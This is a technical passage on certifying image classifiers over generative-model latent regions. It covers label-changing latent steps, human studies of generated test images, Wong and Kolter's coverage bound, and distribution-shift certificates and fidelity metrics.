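Suppose a latent region contains one vector that G maps to a handwritten 5 and another that it maps to a 6. A certificate that f outputs "5" on the whole region then proves that f misclassifies the 6. A classifier that classifies both digits correctly cannot get this certificate, just as a correct classifier failed in the number-line example when the region contained both classes.

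A label-changing move is a latent step after which the generated input has a different true label. Ordinary generator training does little to prevent such moves, because a realistic 6 satisfies the training objective as well as a realistic 5 does. Even a short latent step can change the label, since similar images can have different labels. For example, adding one short stroke that closes the lower loop of a 5 turns it into a 6.

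### From a 5 to a 6

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present a tool called Mimicry that makes such moves on purpose. It uses a GAN that takes the desired class as an extra input. Mimicry might first generate a 5 and run the classifier on it. If the classifier's second guess is "6", Mimicry also generates a 6 and mixes the two latent vectors:

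w′ = κw₅ + (1 − κ)w₆, with κ between 0 and 1.

The latent vectors have several layers, and each layer can have its own κ. Mimicry searches for a mixture to which the classifier assigns about equal probabilities for the two digits.

About 20 people looked at ten such mixtures of handwritten digits and selected every digit they recognised. They chose the original digit in 46% of cases and the target digit in 42%, so on average they were about as undecided as the classifier. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 19% and 6%, because many of the mixtures looked like neither class.

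A verifier has the weights of both f and G, so it can compute where f's answer changes along a path from a 5 to a 6, but not where the true label changes, because neither network contains that information. Suppose people see a 5 on the first 40% of the path, a 6 on the last 40%, and disagree in between. A sensible requirement would be "5" on the first part, "6" on the last, and either answer in the middle. Those percentages have to come from people looking at the images, and another pair of digits would need new percentages. If the developer requires "5" on the first 70% of the path, the proof can succeed only if f is wrong between 60% and 70%.

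### Classifiers that ignore real changes

Training can produce classifiers that satisfy such a faulty requirement by ignoring real changes, a fault known as excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied changes of any size that alter the true label but not the output of one of the network's inner layers. Tramèr and colleagues build on this work, but consider only small pixel changes and f's final answer. In their examples the true label changes and f's answer does not, which is the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples.

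The digit classifier described earlier, which has a certificate for 87% of test images, has this fault. On 100 automatically edited digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the digits people saw only 63% of the time.

Training for robustness made networks more likely to miss changes in the true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An ordinary network gave the new label on 33% of them, and a network trained to resist changes of that size gave it on none. The samples are small, since only about a fifth of the 100 edits at this radius changed the label. Across a series of networks trained at increasing radii, those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

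Such a network can still score well on ordinary test images, because few of them show a digit that is almost another digit. It can also rely on features that happen to predict the label in one collection. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in the standard digit collection, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it, but it is probably a poor clue for digits in general. Rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree more often with people, though those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

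These experiments used pixel changes, but the same thing could happen in latent space. Suppose f fails verification on a latent box around a 5, and the developer then trains f on images from the box, all labelled "5". If some of those images show a 6, f learns to call those 6s "5", and the next proof may succeed because f has become worse. The risk is probably greater than with small pixel balls, since a latent step can change a whole stroke.

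### Squiggles, where a program computes the true label

To find out how often f is really wrong after a latent step, one has to know the true label of the new image. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a collection called Squiggles in which a program can compute it. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they mostly analyse, the position on the curve at time t is

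Σ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), with i from 1 to 300 and t from −2 to 2.

The latent vector has 1,200 numbers, four for each wave. A program computes 100 points along the curve, connects them with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. It also uses the points to draw a 60-by-60-pixel image. The latent vector thus determines both the image and the label, so the program can recompute the label after any latent step.

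Kindermans and Staats trained a common type of image classifier on 66,355,200 of these images, using each one once. It labelled 98.75% of new images correctly. The task needs a lot of data, since accuracy was 97.95% with about 2 million training images and 89.35% with about 33,000.

They then attacked the classifier f by searching for latent steps that would change its answer, using nine limits on step length from 0.01875 to 4.8. After each search they recomputed the label and compared f's answer with it. The lowest accuracy across the nine limits was 94.8%, at a limit of 0.075. A pixel attack of Euclidean size 0.15, which is very hard to spot, reduced accuracy to 12.86%, though latent and pixel sizes are in different units.

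Some of the remaining errors may come from details too small to see. With images of 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy was 99.59% without an attack and 98.62% under the strongest latent attack.

Accuracy did not keep falling as the latent steps grew. Longer steps changed the true label more often, but they could also make a curve easier to classify by moving it well past the point where the label changes. For example, a curve that at first nearly touched itself might end up with an obvious crossing.

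If Kindermans and Staats had assumed that the labels stay fixed, they would have counted many correct answers as errors. Suppose that an attack changes the true label of 30 curves out of 100, and that the classifier changes its answer on 25 of these and on 3 of the other 70. With recomputed labels, the classifier makes 8 errors: the 5 curves on which it kept an outdated answer and the 3 on which it changed its answer although the true label had not changed. With fixed labels, the count is 28, which includes the 25 correct answers and leaves out the 5 outdated ones.

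*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) keeps each image's original label when counting results. An attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the altered image to a chosen class, and the reported success rate on handwritten digits is 92.86%. This rate measures the classifier's errors only if the altered digits kept their true labels. A penalty on pixel differences during training encourages the attack to preserve those labels but does not ensure it.

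The Squiggles search follows f's gradient towards a different answer. It can't steer towards curves whose label changes while f's answer stays the same, because the program that computes the label has no gradient. A search for those errors might bring accuracy below 94.8%.

### What people see in generated test images

No program can compute the true label of a generated photograph, so researchers ask people. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people judge images from five tools that generate tests for classifiers. Each tool started from an image of a known class, always a 5 or a pizza, and changed it until the classifier gave a different answer. An image was valid if it showed something that belongs to the task, even if it no longer showed the original class. Two people judged each image, and the study dropped it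 if they disagreed about whether it was valid.

One of the tools, Sinvad, changes latent vectors. All of its handwritten digits were valid, but only 58% were still 5s. On photographs of house numbers, 90% of its images were valid, and only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. A second tool, which changes a generator's internal features, preserved the label in 54% of valid handwritten digits and 46% of valid house numbers. A tool that adds noise to pixels also altered labels, preserving 99% of them on handwritten digits but only 50% on house numbers.

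For pizzas, the latent tool preserved 83% of the labels and the feature tool 100%. But each tool produced only 20 pizza images, and the 83% is based on six valid ones.

The study included only images on which f's answer had changed, so these percentages don't measure how often a random latent step changes the true label. Suppose 1% of the images from a latent box have a new true label, and f labels all of them correctly but mislabels 0.5% of the other images. About two thirds of the images on which f's answer changed then have a new true label, and this share would be higher if f made fewer errors. A verifier's counterexamples are also images on which f's answer differs from the original label, so a developer should expect f to be right on many of them.

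*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether better generators solve the problem. It compared three kinds of generator, using the same search method and 364 human assessors. The GANs received the class as an input, and the diffusion model received a text prompt naming the class. Again, all the images had fooled the classifier. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes, with label preservation as a share of the valid images.

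| Task | GAN: valid | GAN: label preserved | Diffusion: valid | Diffusion: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 70% | 63% | 40% | 34% |
| House numbers | 36% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32% | 23% | 62% | 69% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 84% | 32% | 94% | 56% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 87% | 51% | 100% | 86% |

The diffusion model did much better on photographs, but nearly half of its valid teddy bear images no longer showed a teddy bear.

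More recent methods can preserve labels better. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a tool that leaves the diffusion model unchanged and adjusts a second network that steers it. Assessors judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for an older diffusion tool. The study had only 20 valid responses, and the assessors agreed only moderately. HyNeA doesn't search a box of latent vectors, so a certificate for its images would have to cover a range of weights in the steering network instead.

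*DILLEMA* (2025) edits a text description of a photograph and generates a new image with the same spatial layout. Its human assessors mostly agreed that the images were valid and realistic. As with the house numbers, however, a valid image may have a different true label from the original.

### Ways to keep the label fixed

One approach is to train a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, or to give the generator the class as an input. Both assume that the generator produces only images of the intended class. The table shows that this assumption often fails when a search targets images that fool the classifier, and verification also covers such images. Even separate generators can overlap. Kindermans and Staats point out that some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable, so a generator trained only on 7s may produce an image that most people read as a 1. They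 also object that treating the classes as separate manifolds removed the true boundary from latent space, so Stutz and colleagues could not measure how close an image lies to it.

Maryam and colleagues, using a prompted diffusion model, set the guidance to 3.5 for the starting images but only 1.4 while altering them. Raising the lower value would probably preserve more labels, but stronger guidance also narrows the range of images.

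Attribute directions restrict the changes to one property, such as the pose of a head. This preserves the label if the property doesn't affect it and nothing else changes. In the GANs that Mimicry uses, the first layers of the latent vector mostly control shape and perspective, the next ones texture, and the last ones colour. Changing only the last layers should not change the label of a car, but it could turn a red traffic light green. The developer therefore has to choose the directions for each task and limit how far to move along them, since a direction that at first only bends a stroke slightly may eventually turn one digit into another.

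Even a small latent ball can contain a change in the true label if the starting image is close to the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats measured this on Squiggles by searching for the shortest latent step that changed the computed label. For about 6% of ordinary test curves, a step of at most 0.01875 changed it, while a typical latent vector in this collection has a length of about 70. A latent ball of that radius around any of these curves contains both true labels, so a successful certificate for the ball would prove that f makes an error inside it. The search may have missed some shorter steps, so the real share could be higher. Among the curves that f misclassified without any attack, the measured share was 53%.

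The developer could leave out such borderline images, but would then have no certificate for some of the inputs on which f is most likely to fail. A radius that is safe for nearly all images may also be too small to include ordinary differences in handwriting.

Another way to limit the changes is to stay near the centre of latent space. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) moved latent vectors towards their average w̄ using w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where a smaller ψ means a stronger pull. They generated digits near the classifier's boundary and asked people whether each one was a plausible member of its class. The share of plausible digits rose from 44% with no pull to 80% at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 68% at ψ = 0.5. The corresponding shares on CIFAR-10 were 52%, 68% and 64%. With 25 images per setting, the final drops could easily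 be chance. The images also became less varied, so the improvement again came with some loss of coverage.

Human spot checks can miss rare label changes. If people examine 300 random images from Z and find no changed label, we can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the region's images have one. That may be enough for a claim about error rates, but not for a deterministic certificate, because a single changed label makes its requirement wrong. People also disagree about borderline images, which matter most here. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter of the house-number images.

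A second classifier can check far more images than people can, but it won't catch mistakes it shares with f. Suppose a verifier proves that both f and a second network output "5" on all of Z. If both were trained on the same digits, they may both fail to detect the stroke that turns a 5 into a 6. A second classifier that made no mistakes would avoid this problem, but the developer could then use it in place of f.

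Some automatic checks don't use the label. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that accept an image if it resembles the training data. Their results matched people's judgments of validity 78% of the time, but they accepted every one of Sinvad's house numbers, most of which no longer showed a 5. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how far an image is from its original in a representation space, where distances are meant to reflect differences in meaning. Many of its test images stay close to their originals by this measure, but a 5 and a 6 that differ by one stroke might be close too.

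A second network is more useful for choosing which images to examine than for labeling them. To find the true boundary in Squiggles, Kindermans and Staats used a network trained on another family of curves to guide the search, but took the label from the program. With photographs, people could provide the labels instead, looking only at images where the second network's prediction changes.

In some tasks the required answer can change along with the image. In the road benchmark from the 2026 competition, moving the vehicle changes both the true distance and the required estimate, so a correct estimator can pass. This works only if the generator draws the vehicle at the requested distance. If it draws the vehicle at 30 metres when the requested distance is 20, a correct estimate of 30 fails and a wrong estimate of 20 passes.

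## Bounding the gap from the generator's training objective

If a developer trains a generator to reproduce real images and the training loss ends up low, the generated set should come close to those images. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) proved a bound on the coverage distance ε in terms of quantities from the training loss. Their generators learn from pairs (x, x′), where x is a source image and x′ is an altered version of it, such as the same photograph with fog. Developers have to collect these pairs, but they don't need a formula for the alteration. The generator G takes x and a latent vector z and returns an altered image G(z, x).

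Wong and Kolter define two properties for the images that G makes from a ball of latent vectors. The "necessary subset" property holds for a pair if at least one of these images lies within a fixed error of x′, which is the coverage premise for a single altered image. The "sufficient likelihood" property holds if x′ has at least a fixed probability density when z is drawn at random from the ball, which matters for generating extra training images. A certificate needs only the necessary subset property, because its proof covers rare outputs as well as common ones.

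### The conditional variational autoencoder

The generator is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

- The encoder receives both x and x′ and returns a normal distribution over latent vectors that should reproduce x′.
- The prior network receives only x and returns a normal distribution over latent vectors for alterations of x in general.
- The decoder G turns x and a latent vector into an altered image.

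Training rewards G for reproducing x′ from latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution, and penalises the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ; it is 0 when they are identical and has no upper limit. The penalty matters because the latent region has to be fixed without knowing x′. The region is a ball around the prior's mean, with each coordinate measured in the prior's standard deviations.

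### The theorem

Suppose that for a given pair, training has reached two thresholds:

- The log probability density of x′, averaged over the encoder's distribution, is at least R.
- The KL divergence is at most ½ ΣKᵢ, where Kᵢ/2 bounds the divergence in latent coordinate i.

Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution with as many coordinates as the latent space. The theorem guarantees a latent vector z within

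Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

of the prior's mean for which

‖G(z, x) − x′‖² ≤ −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α).

Here m is the number of pixel values in an image, and B = √b, where b is the larger solution of b − log b = 1 + K and K is the largest of the Kᵢ. B equals 1 if every Kᵢ is 0 and is larger otherwise.

The decoder models x′ as normally distributed around G(z, x) with variance 1, so the log density of x′ is −½‖G(z, x) − x′‖² − (m/2) log 2π. If its average is at least R, the mean squared reconstruction error, summed over all pixel values, is at most M = −(2R + m log 2π). The theorem's error bound therefore simplifies to M/(1 − α).

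The proof is a version of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. The central ball of the encoder's distribution has probability 1 − α. If every latent vector in the ball gave a squared error above M/(1 − α), these vectors alone would push the average above M. So at least one vector in the ball has a squared error of at most M/(1 − α), which is 20 when M = 10 and α = 0.5.

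The radius converts this ball into the prior's units. The encoder's distribution can be at most B times as wide as the prior's, and their means can be at most √(ΣKᵢ) apart. By the triangle inequality, the combined effect is at most the sum of the two.

As R approaches its maximum and the Kᵢ approach 0, the error bound goes to 0 and the radius to r. Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may not reach these limits. An autoencoder can't reach both when the alterations vary, because if every Kᵢ is 0, the encoder's distribution is the same for every alteration of x, and z carries no information about which one to draw. For z to reliably distinguish 12 equally common alterations, the average KL divergence must be at least log 12, or about 2.5.

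### Putting in the reported numbers

Wong and Kolter tested the method on three datasets. The first contains handwritten digits that a program rotates, rescales and moves around a larger frame. The second contains CIFAR-10 photographs altered by 12 corruptions, including fog, snow and several kinds of blur. The third contains about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The errors in the table are squared differences from x′, averaged over pixel values and test pairs.

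| Data | Latent radius used | Closest image found | Random image | Farthest image found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 69.3 |
| Lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 | 65.8 |

Wong and Kolter got the radii in the table from the smallest ball that contained the encoder's mean for every pair in a validation set, not from the theorem.

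For a digit pair with the average KL divergence of 22.2, the Kᵢ must add up to at least 44.4, which contributes about 6.7 to the theorem's radius. (The appendix leaves out the factor ½ in the KL threshold, but the standard definition of KL divergence requires it.) The latent space has 128 coordinates, so the ball that contains half of the normal distribution has r ≈ 11.3. Even with B = 1, the theorem's radius would be 18, more than the 14 used in the paper. B is smallest, at about 1.44, when the divergence is spread evenly over the coordinates, and the radius is then 23.

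A smaller 1 − α would reduce r, but 1 − α would have to be below 10⁻²² to bring the total down to 14. The error bound would then be more than 10²² times M. The lighting model has the same problem, since its theoretical radius is at least 27 and the radius in use is 17.

The theorem therefore can't justify the latent regions in these experiments. The regions may still be useful, since a direct search found fairly close images in them. The theorem has to allow for an encoder distribution that is both too wide and off-centre, but trained encoders usually return distributions narrower than the prior.

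A second theorem bounds the error of a random image from the ball. The bound is M/(1 − α) times a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. For the digit model, with the divergence again spread evenly, this factor is a product of 128 numbers that each exceed e¹⁰⁰, but the measured error of a random digit was only about five times that of the closest one.

Even the measured errors are large for the stability premise. The theorem sums squared errors over pixel values while the table averages them, so an error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a sum of about 15, or a Euclidean distance of 3.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, at least one of the 3,072 values is then off by at least 18 brightness steps. The larger CIFAR-10 radius in the 2026 verification competition was 8 steps. Some pairs will be closer than the average suggests, because a few large errors can dominate it, but a typical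 pixel-ball proof would probably fail to cover many of the altered photographs.

A modest amount of data may be enough, at least for simple alterations. With one altered copy per digit, the closest-image error was 0.10, about the same as with an unlimited supply of new copies.

### One pair, or every pair

The theorem applies to a pair that meets the thresholds, but training lowers the average loss over many pairs, and a low average doesn't guarantee that every pair meets them. If G reproduces 99% of the altered images perfectly and has a squared error of 100 on the rest, the average error is only 1. Wu and colleagues, who build on the theorem, claim that if the loss over the whole population is bounded, a suitable latent vector exists "for any clean and perturbed pair" from the real shift, which doesn't follow.

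As with the earth-mover distance, a bound on the average limits only the share of bad pairs. If the mean reconstruction error averages M over all real pairs, at most a tenth of the pairs can have an error above 10M, but those might all show heavy fog. The same reasoning applies to the KL divergence, so one could state a version of the theorem that holds for most pairs, though its bounds would be even looser.

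Checking the thresholds for each new pair instead would require both x and x′. With both, one can get a tighter answer by searching the latent ball directly for the closest image. A deployed camera usually supplies only x′, because there is no fog-free photo of the same moment.

The thresholds also give no information about kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Wong and Kolter held three corruptions out of training and tested their classifiers on them. A classifier trained with strong latent noise labelled 84.7% of images correctly under the 12 corruptions used in training, but only 65.0% under the other three.

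### What else the latent ball contains

The theorem guarantees one good image in the ball but places no limit on the others. Wong and Kolter demonstrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a² at the centre. As a grows, the function's average under a normal distribution goes to 0 while its maximum grows without limit. Similarly, a decoder can have a tiny average error and still decode a few latent vectors into nonsense or into images with a different true label.

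They don't treat a large maximum error as a fault in itself, because a digit turned to the left is far from the same digit turned to the right, and both are valid. They also prefer a ball that is too large to one that is too small, so that an evaluation doesn't leave out real alterations. For a certificate, a larger ball is more likely to include changes that alter the correct label. At the full radius of the lighting model, an attack found images with dark shadows that began to hide the objects to be classified.

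A smaller ball excludes these images but also some real alterations. In the CIFAR-10 model, a radius of 5 includes all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. Randomized smoothing in latent space certified the best classifier on 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and on none at radius 10.2. These certificates therefore mostly cover blur and compression, although the generator had also learned to generate fog.

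### Certified results with deterministic proofs

Wu and colleagues replaced smoothing with deterministic proofs and used much smaller generators with eight latent coordinates. They took the first 100 test images that a classifier labelled correctly and gave the verifier 20 minutes for each proof. The table shows how many images received a certificate.

| Alteration | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
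|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10: brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Some proofs may have failed only because the verifier ran out of time. Tightening the bounds around spurious counterexamples helped a little. For fog, with one choice of networks, it raised the average certifiable radius from 0.27 to 0.29.

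All these radii are small. Even if 0.5 limits each coordinate separately, fewer than one in 2,000 random latent vectors falls within it. An argument like Wong and Kolter's would then have to multiply M by more than 2,000, so it offers almost no assurance that a region this size contains the real alterations. The region may still contain them if the encoder places them close to the prior's mean, but one would have to measure this.

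In another experiment, Wu and colleagues compared training methods on sheared digits. Two methods gave similar accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at radius 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of images for one and 73.8% for the other. Accuracy on samples is therefore a poor substitute for a proof. Training on the generator's outputs raised the certified share to 86.6%, the best result, but such training can also teach a classifier the generator's mistakes, as with the 5s that turn into 6s.

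Wu and colleagues concede that the conditions of Wong and Kolter's theorem "may not hold in practice". They want people to inspect counterexamples and check whether the generator captures the real shift. They also warn that collecting pairs, such as photographs of the same street at different times of day, can be expensive.

### Gaussian latent codes

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that uses an encoder and no generator. The encoder maps each image to a latent code. The classifier fits a normal distribution to the codes of each class and picks the class whose distribution best fits a new code, taking class frequencies into account. A formula gives the distance a code can move before the answer changes. Dividing this distance by an upper bound on how much the encoder stretches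 small changes near the image gives a certified radius in pixel space.

Let P be the distribution of real codes and Q the fitted mixture of normal distributions. If the KL divergence of P from Q is at most κ, then

certified accuracy on P ≥ certified accuracy on Q − √(κ/2).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the total variation distance by √(κ/2), then transfers the rate from Q to P as in the error-rate argument for generated records. A divergence of 0.02 weakens the guarantee by 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 weakens it by 100, which leaves no guarantee.

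The value of κ is unknown. Emmanouilidis and colleagues tested whether the codes of each class look normally distributed, and every class passed. Their test checks for asymmetry and unusually heavy or light tails, so a distribution can pass it and still differ from a normal one in other ways. The result also can't be converted into a value for κ. The proof compares only the shares of codes that have a certificate, whether or not the answers are right. To bound accuracy in the strict sense, κ would have to compare codes together with their true labels.

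This method does not need κ. The encoder gives each real photograph its own code, and the photograph gets its own certified radius, so one can measure the share of labelled test photographs that the classifier gets right with a large enough radius. The reported shares are 78.2% for CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 45.7% for ImageNet at a radius of 1. These results depend on an estimate of how much the encoder amplifies changes to an image. If that estimate is too low, the certified radii are too large.

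A generator does not have this advantage, because its certificate covers generated images and not real photographs. The KL bound is also useless for comparing the two directly, because the divergence is infinite if generated images lie on a thin surface that contains practically no real photographs.

### Certificates under a bounded distribution shift

Other certificates start from a classifier's performance on one distribution and bound its performance on every distribution within a set distance. We can use them here by taking generated images as the starting distribution and real images as the shifted one.

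Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance h, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their bound needs only the mean and variance of the classifier's loss on the starting distribution, so it works for very large networks. If f makes no errors on generated images, the formula reduces to

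real error rate ≤ h²(2 − h²).

The bound is 2% for h = 0.1 and 44% for h = 0.5. If f is wrong on 1% of generated images, the bound for h = 0.1 rises to 5.7%.

The user has to supply h. When only the class frequencies change, the user can calculate h from the old and new frequencies. Estimating h from image files is much harder. Weber and colleagues point out that a finite sample is always at distance 1 from any continuous distribution, including the one it came from. The true distance between generated and real images is usually also practically 1, as is the total variation distance, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100%.

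Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid this problem by measuring the shift with the earth-mover distance. Their classifier adds random noise to each input before labelling it. Two nearby images become hard to tell apart under the noise, so the classifier must treat them similarly on average. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the shift has size w, accuracy changes by at most

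erf( w / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. A shift of 0.1σ costs at most 4 percentage points and a shift of σ at most 38. The distance between images with different true labels counts as infinite, so the theorem assumes that the shift preserves labels.

Kumar and colleagues apply this to changes that a formula can describe, such as colour shifts. One classifier, which randomly picks a single colour channel, has a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. The researchers leave changes in weather and facial expression to future work because their distance measures are fixed formulas that may not suit them.

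The theorem can also be combined with a generator when the distance between images is Euclidean. The resulting bound uses w, the average distance from a real altered image to the closest generated image with the same true label. If the noisy classifier has a proven accuracy of at least c on every generated image, its accuracy on real ones is at least c − erf(w/(2√2σ)). Unlike κ and h, w is an average that one can estimate from held-out pairs.

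The available generators are not accurate enough for this, though. The CIFAR-10 error in Wong and Kolter's table implies an average distance of at most 3.9. If the true value is close to that, the guarantee loses more than 99 percentage points even with σ = 0.5, which is very strong noise for pixel values between 0 and 1. Limiting the loss to 10 points would require an average distance of about 0.13, or roughly half a brightness step per pixel value.

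## Measuring fidelity on held-out data

A developer who can't derive a useful coverage distance from the training loss can still measure one on held-out data, meaning real inputs not used to train the generator or choose Z. For each held-out input, the developer searches Z for the latent vector whose output is closest to it, and counts the input as covered if the search finds an output within ε. The search may overlook the best latent vector, so the number of inputs counted as uncovered is an upper bound on the true number in the held-out set.

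### Counting misses

Let p be the miss rate, the share of real inputs in scope that lie farther than ε from the generated set. A sample of n independent inputs contains no misses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. If the developer finds no misses, the 95% confidence upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 inputs. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and five raise it to about 10.5/n.

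If the certificate and stability premises also hold, f is wrong on at most this share of real inputs. However, running f on the same inputs with their labels would also bound its error rate.

Instead of choosing ε beforehand, the developer can set it to the largest distance in the sample, and the same limit of 3/n applies. If more than 3/n of all real inputs lay beyond that distance, n independent draws would have had less than a 5% chance of including none of them. The stability proof must then succeed at this ε, however large it is.

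The limit gives little assurance about rare cases such as the overturned lorry. If one road image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none.

The 3/n rule requires data that has not influenced the generator, so a developer who retrains the generator to remove the misses has to collect a new sample. The 2021 controller work measured distances of this kind for runway images, but it used its training images, so the rule does not apply to its figures.

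The inputs must also be independent and come from the conditions the system will face. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds of one drive. If the frames instead come from 30 drives, and frames within a drive look much alike, n is closer to 30 and the limit closer to 10%. A sample collected in summer gives no limit for driving in snow.

### Pixel, feature and output distances

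The distance must be one for which we can prove that f keeps its answer within ε. Verifiers can prove this for pixel distances, but pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) note in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that shifting a picture by one pixel can produce a large distance even though the picture looks the same. If the picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, every pixel changes completely. A generator could therefore reproduce an input almost perfectly and still be far from it in pixel distance. Conversely, a 5 and a 6 that differ by one short stroke are close in pixel distance.

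Feature distance compares the values that two images produce in an inner layer of another network, usually one trained to classify photographs. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses a layer near the end of such a network. It reports that earlier layers worked considerably worse, presumably because they put more weight on the exact position of things. A network that estimates the distance to a vehicle depends on exact positions, though ignoring them may be sensible for judging pictures in general. Naeem and colleagues found that features learned from photographs often behave unexpectedly on very different images, such as handwritten digits, and that a network with random weights gave more sensible results there.

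A small feature distance also doesn't imply that f gives the same answer, since f may respond to details that the feature network ignores.

Output distance compares f's outputs on the real and the generated image. If a real input x has label y and the certificate covers its generated neighbour, the two outputs are equal exactly when f(x) = y, so measuring this distance amounts to testing f on x.

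One can also measure distance in one of f's inner layers and prove that the output of the remaining layers does not change within ε there. Coverage and stability then both use this distance, and the argument from the certificate to real inputs works as before. But the label premise becomes harder to satisfy. If the early layers of f do not respond to the stroke that turns a 5 into a 6, a real 6 may lie within ε of a generated 5.

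### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Researchers usually compare generators using scores computed from random samples of real and generated images in a feature space, and rarely count misses at a fixed ε. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such scores because a single number can't distinguish a generator that makes bad images from one that leaves images out. In the version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, precision is the probability that a random generated image falls within the range of real images, and recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the range of generated images.

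"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" estimates the ranges of real and generated images from 50,000 of each. It places a ball around each real image that just reaches its third-nearest neighbour among the other real images. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that lie in at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated images.

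Naeem and colleagues object that an isolated image gets a very large ball, which may contain images quite unlike it. They propose two scores that use only the balls around real images. Density is the number of these balls that contain a generated image, averaged over all generated images and divided by k. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

An example on a number line, with k = 1, shows how far the scores can differ. The real inputs are 0, 1, 5 and 6, and the generated ones are 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 12. Each real input is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour, so the real balls run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 4 to 6 and 5 to 7. The generated balls run from −0.2 to 0.6, 0.2 to 1, 0.6 to 1.8 and, for the isolated output 12, 1.2 to 22.8.

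| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 lie in a real ball, 12 does not | 75% |
| Recall | all four real inputs lie in a generated ball | 100% |
| Density | the outputs lie in 2, 2, 1 and 0 real balls, an average of 5/4 | 125% |
| Coverage score | the balls around 0 and 1 contain an output, those around 5 and 6 do not | 50% |

Recall is 100% because the real inputs 5 and 6 both lie in the large ball around 12, even though the outputs nearest to them are 3.8 and 4.8 away. Density exceeds 100% although one output in four is invalid. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models (2025)* treats recall and the coverage score as two estimates of the same quantity, which is one end of a curve that relates precision to recall. Here recall is 100% and coverage is 50%.

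The coverage score does reflect the missing group, but even a perfect generator would average only 57% with so few points. Naeem and colleagues derived a formula for this average, which gives 96.9% with their recommended settings of k = 5 and 10,000 each of real and generated images. They found no such formula for precision and recall, because a perfect generator's scores on those measures depend on the data.

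### Which premise each score concerns

Recall and the coverage score are evidence about the coverage premise, but neither gives a value for ε, because each ball has its own radius, set by how close together the sampled images lie. Published scores also often use training images as the real sample, so a generator that has memorised them can score well.

Precision and density concern surplus inputs, so they give an idea of how many of a verifier's counterexamples will be false alarms. If the real sample contains all ten digits, both scores count a clear 6 as valid even when it comes from the latent region for 5s. Comparing that region's outputs with only real 5s would give some evidence about label-changing moves, as long as the features distinguish a 5 from a similar 6. None of the four scores measures stability, because none involves f.

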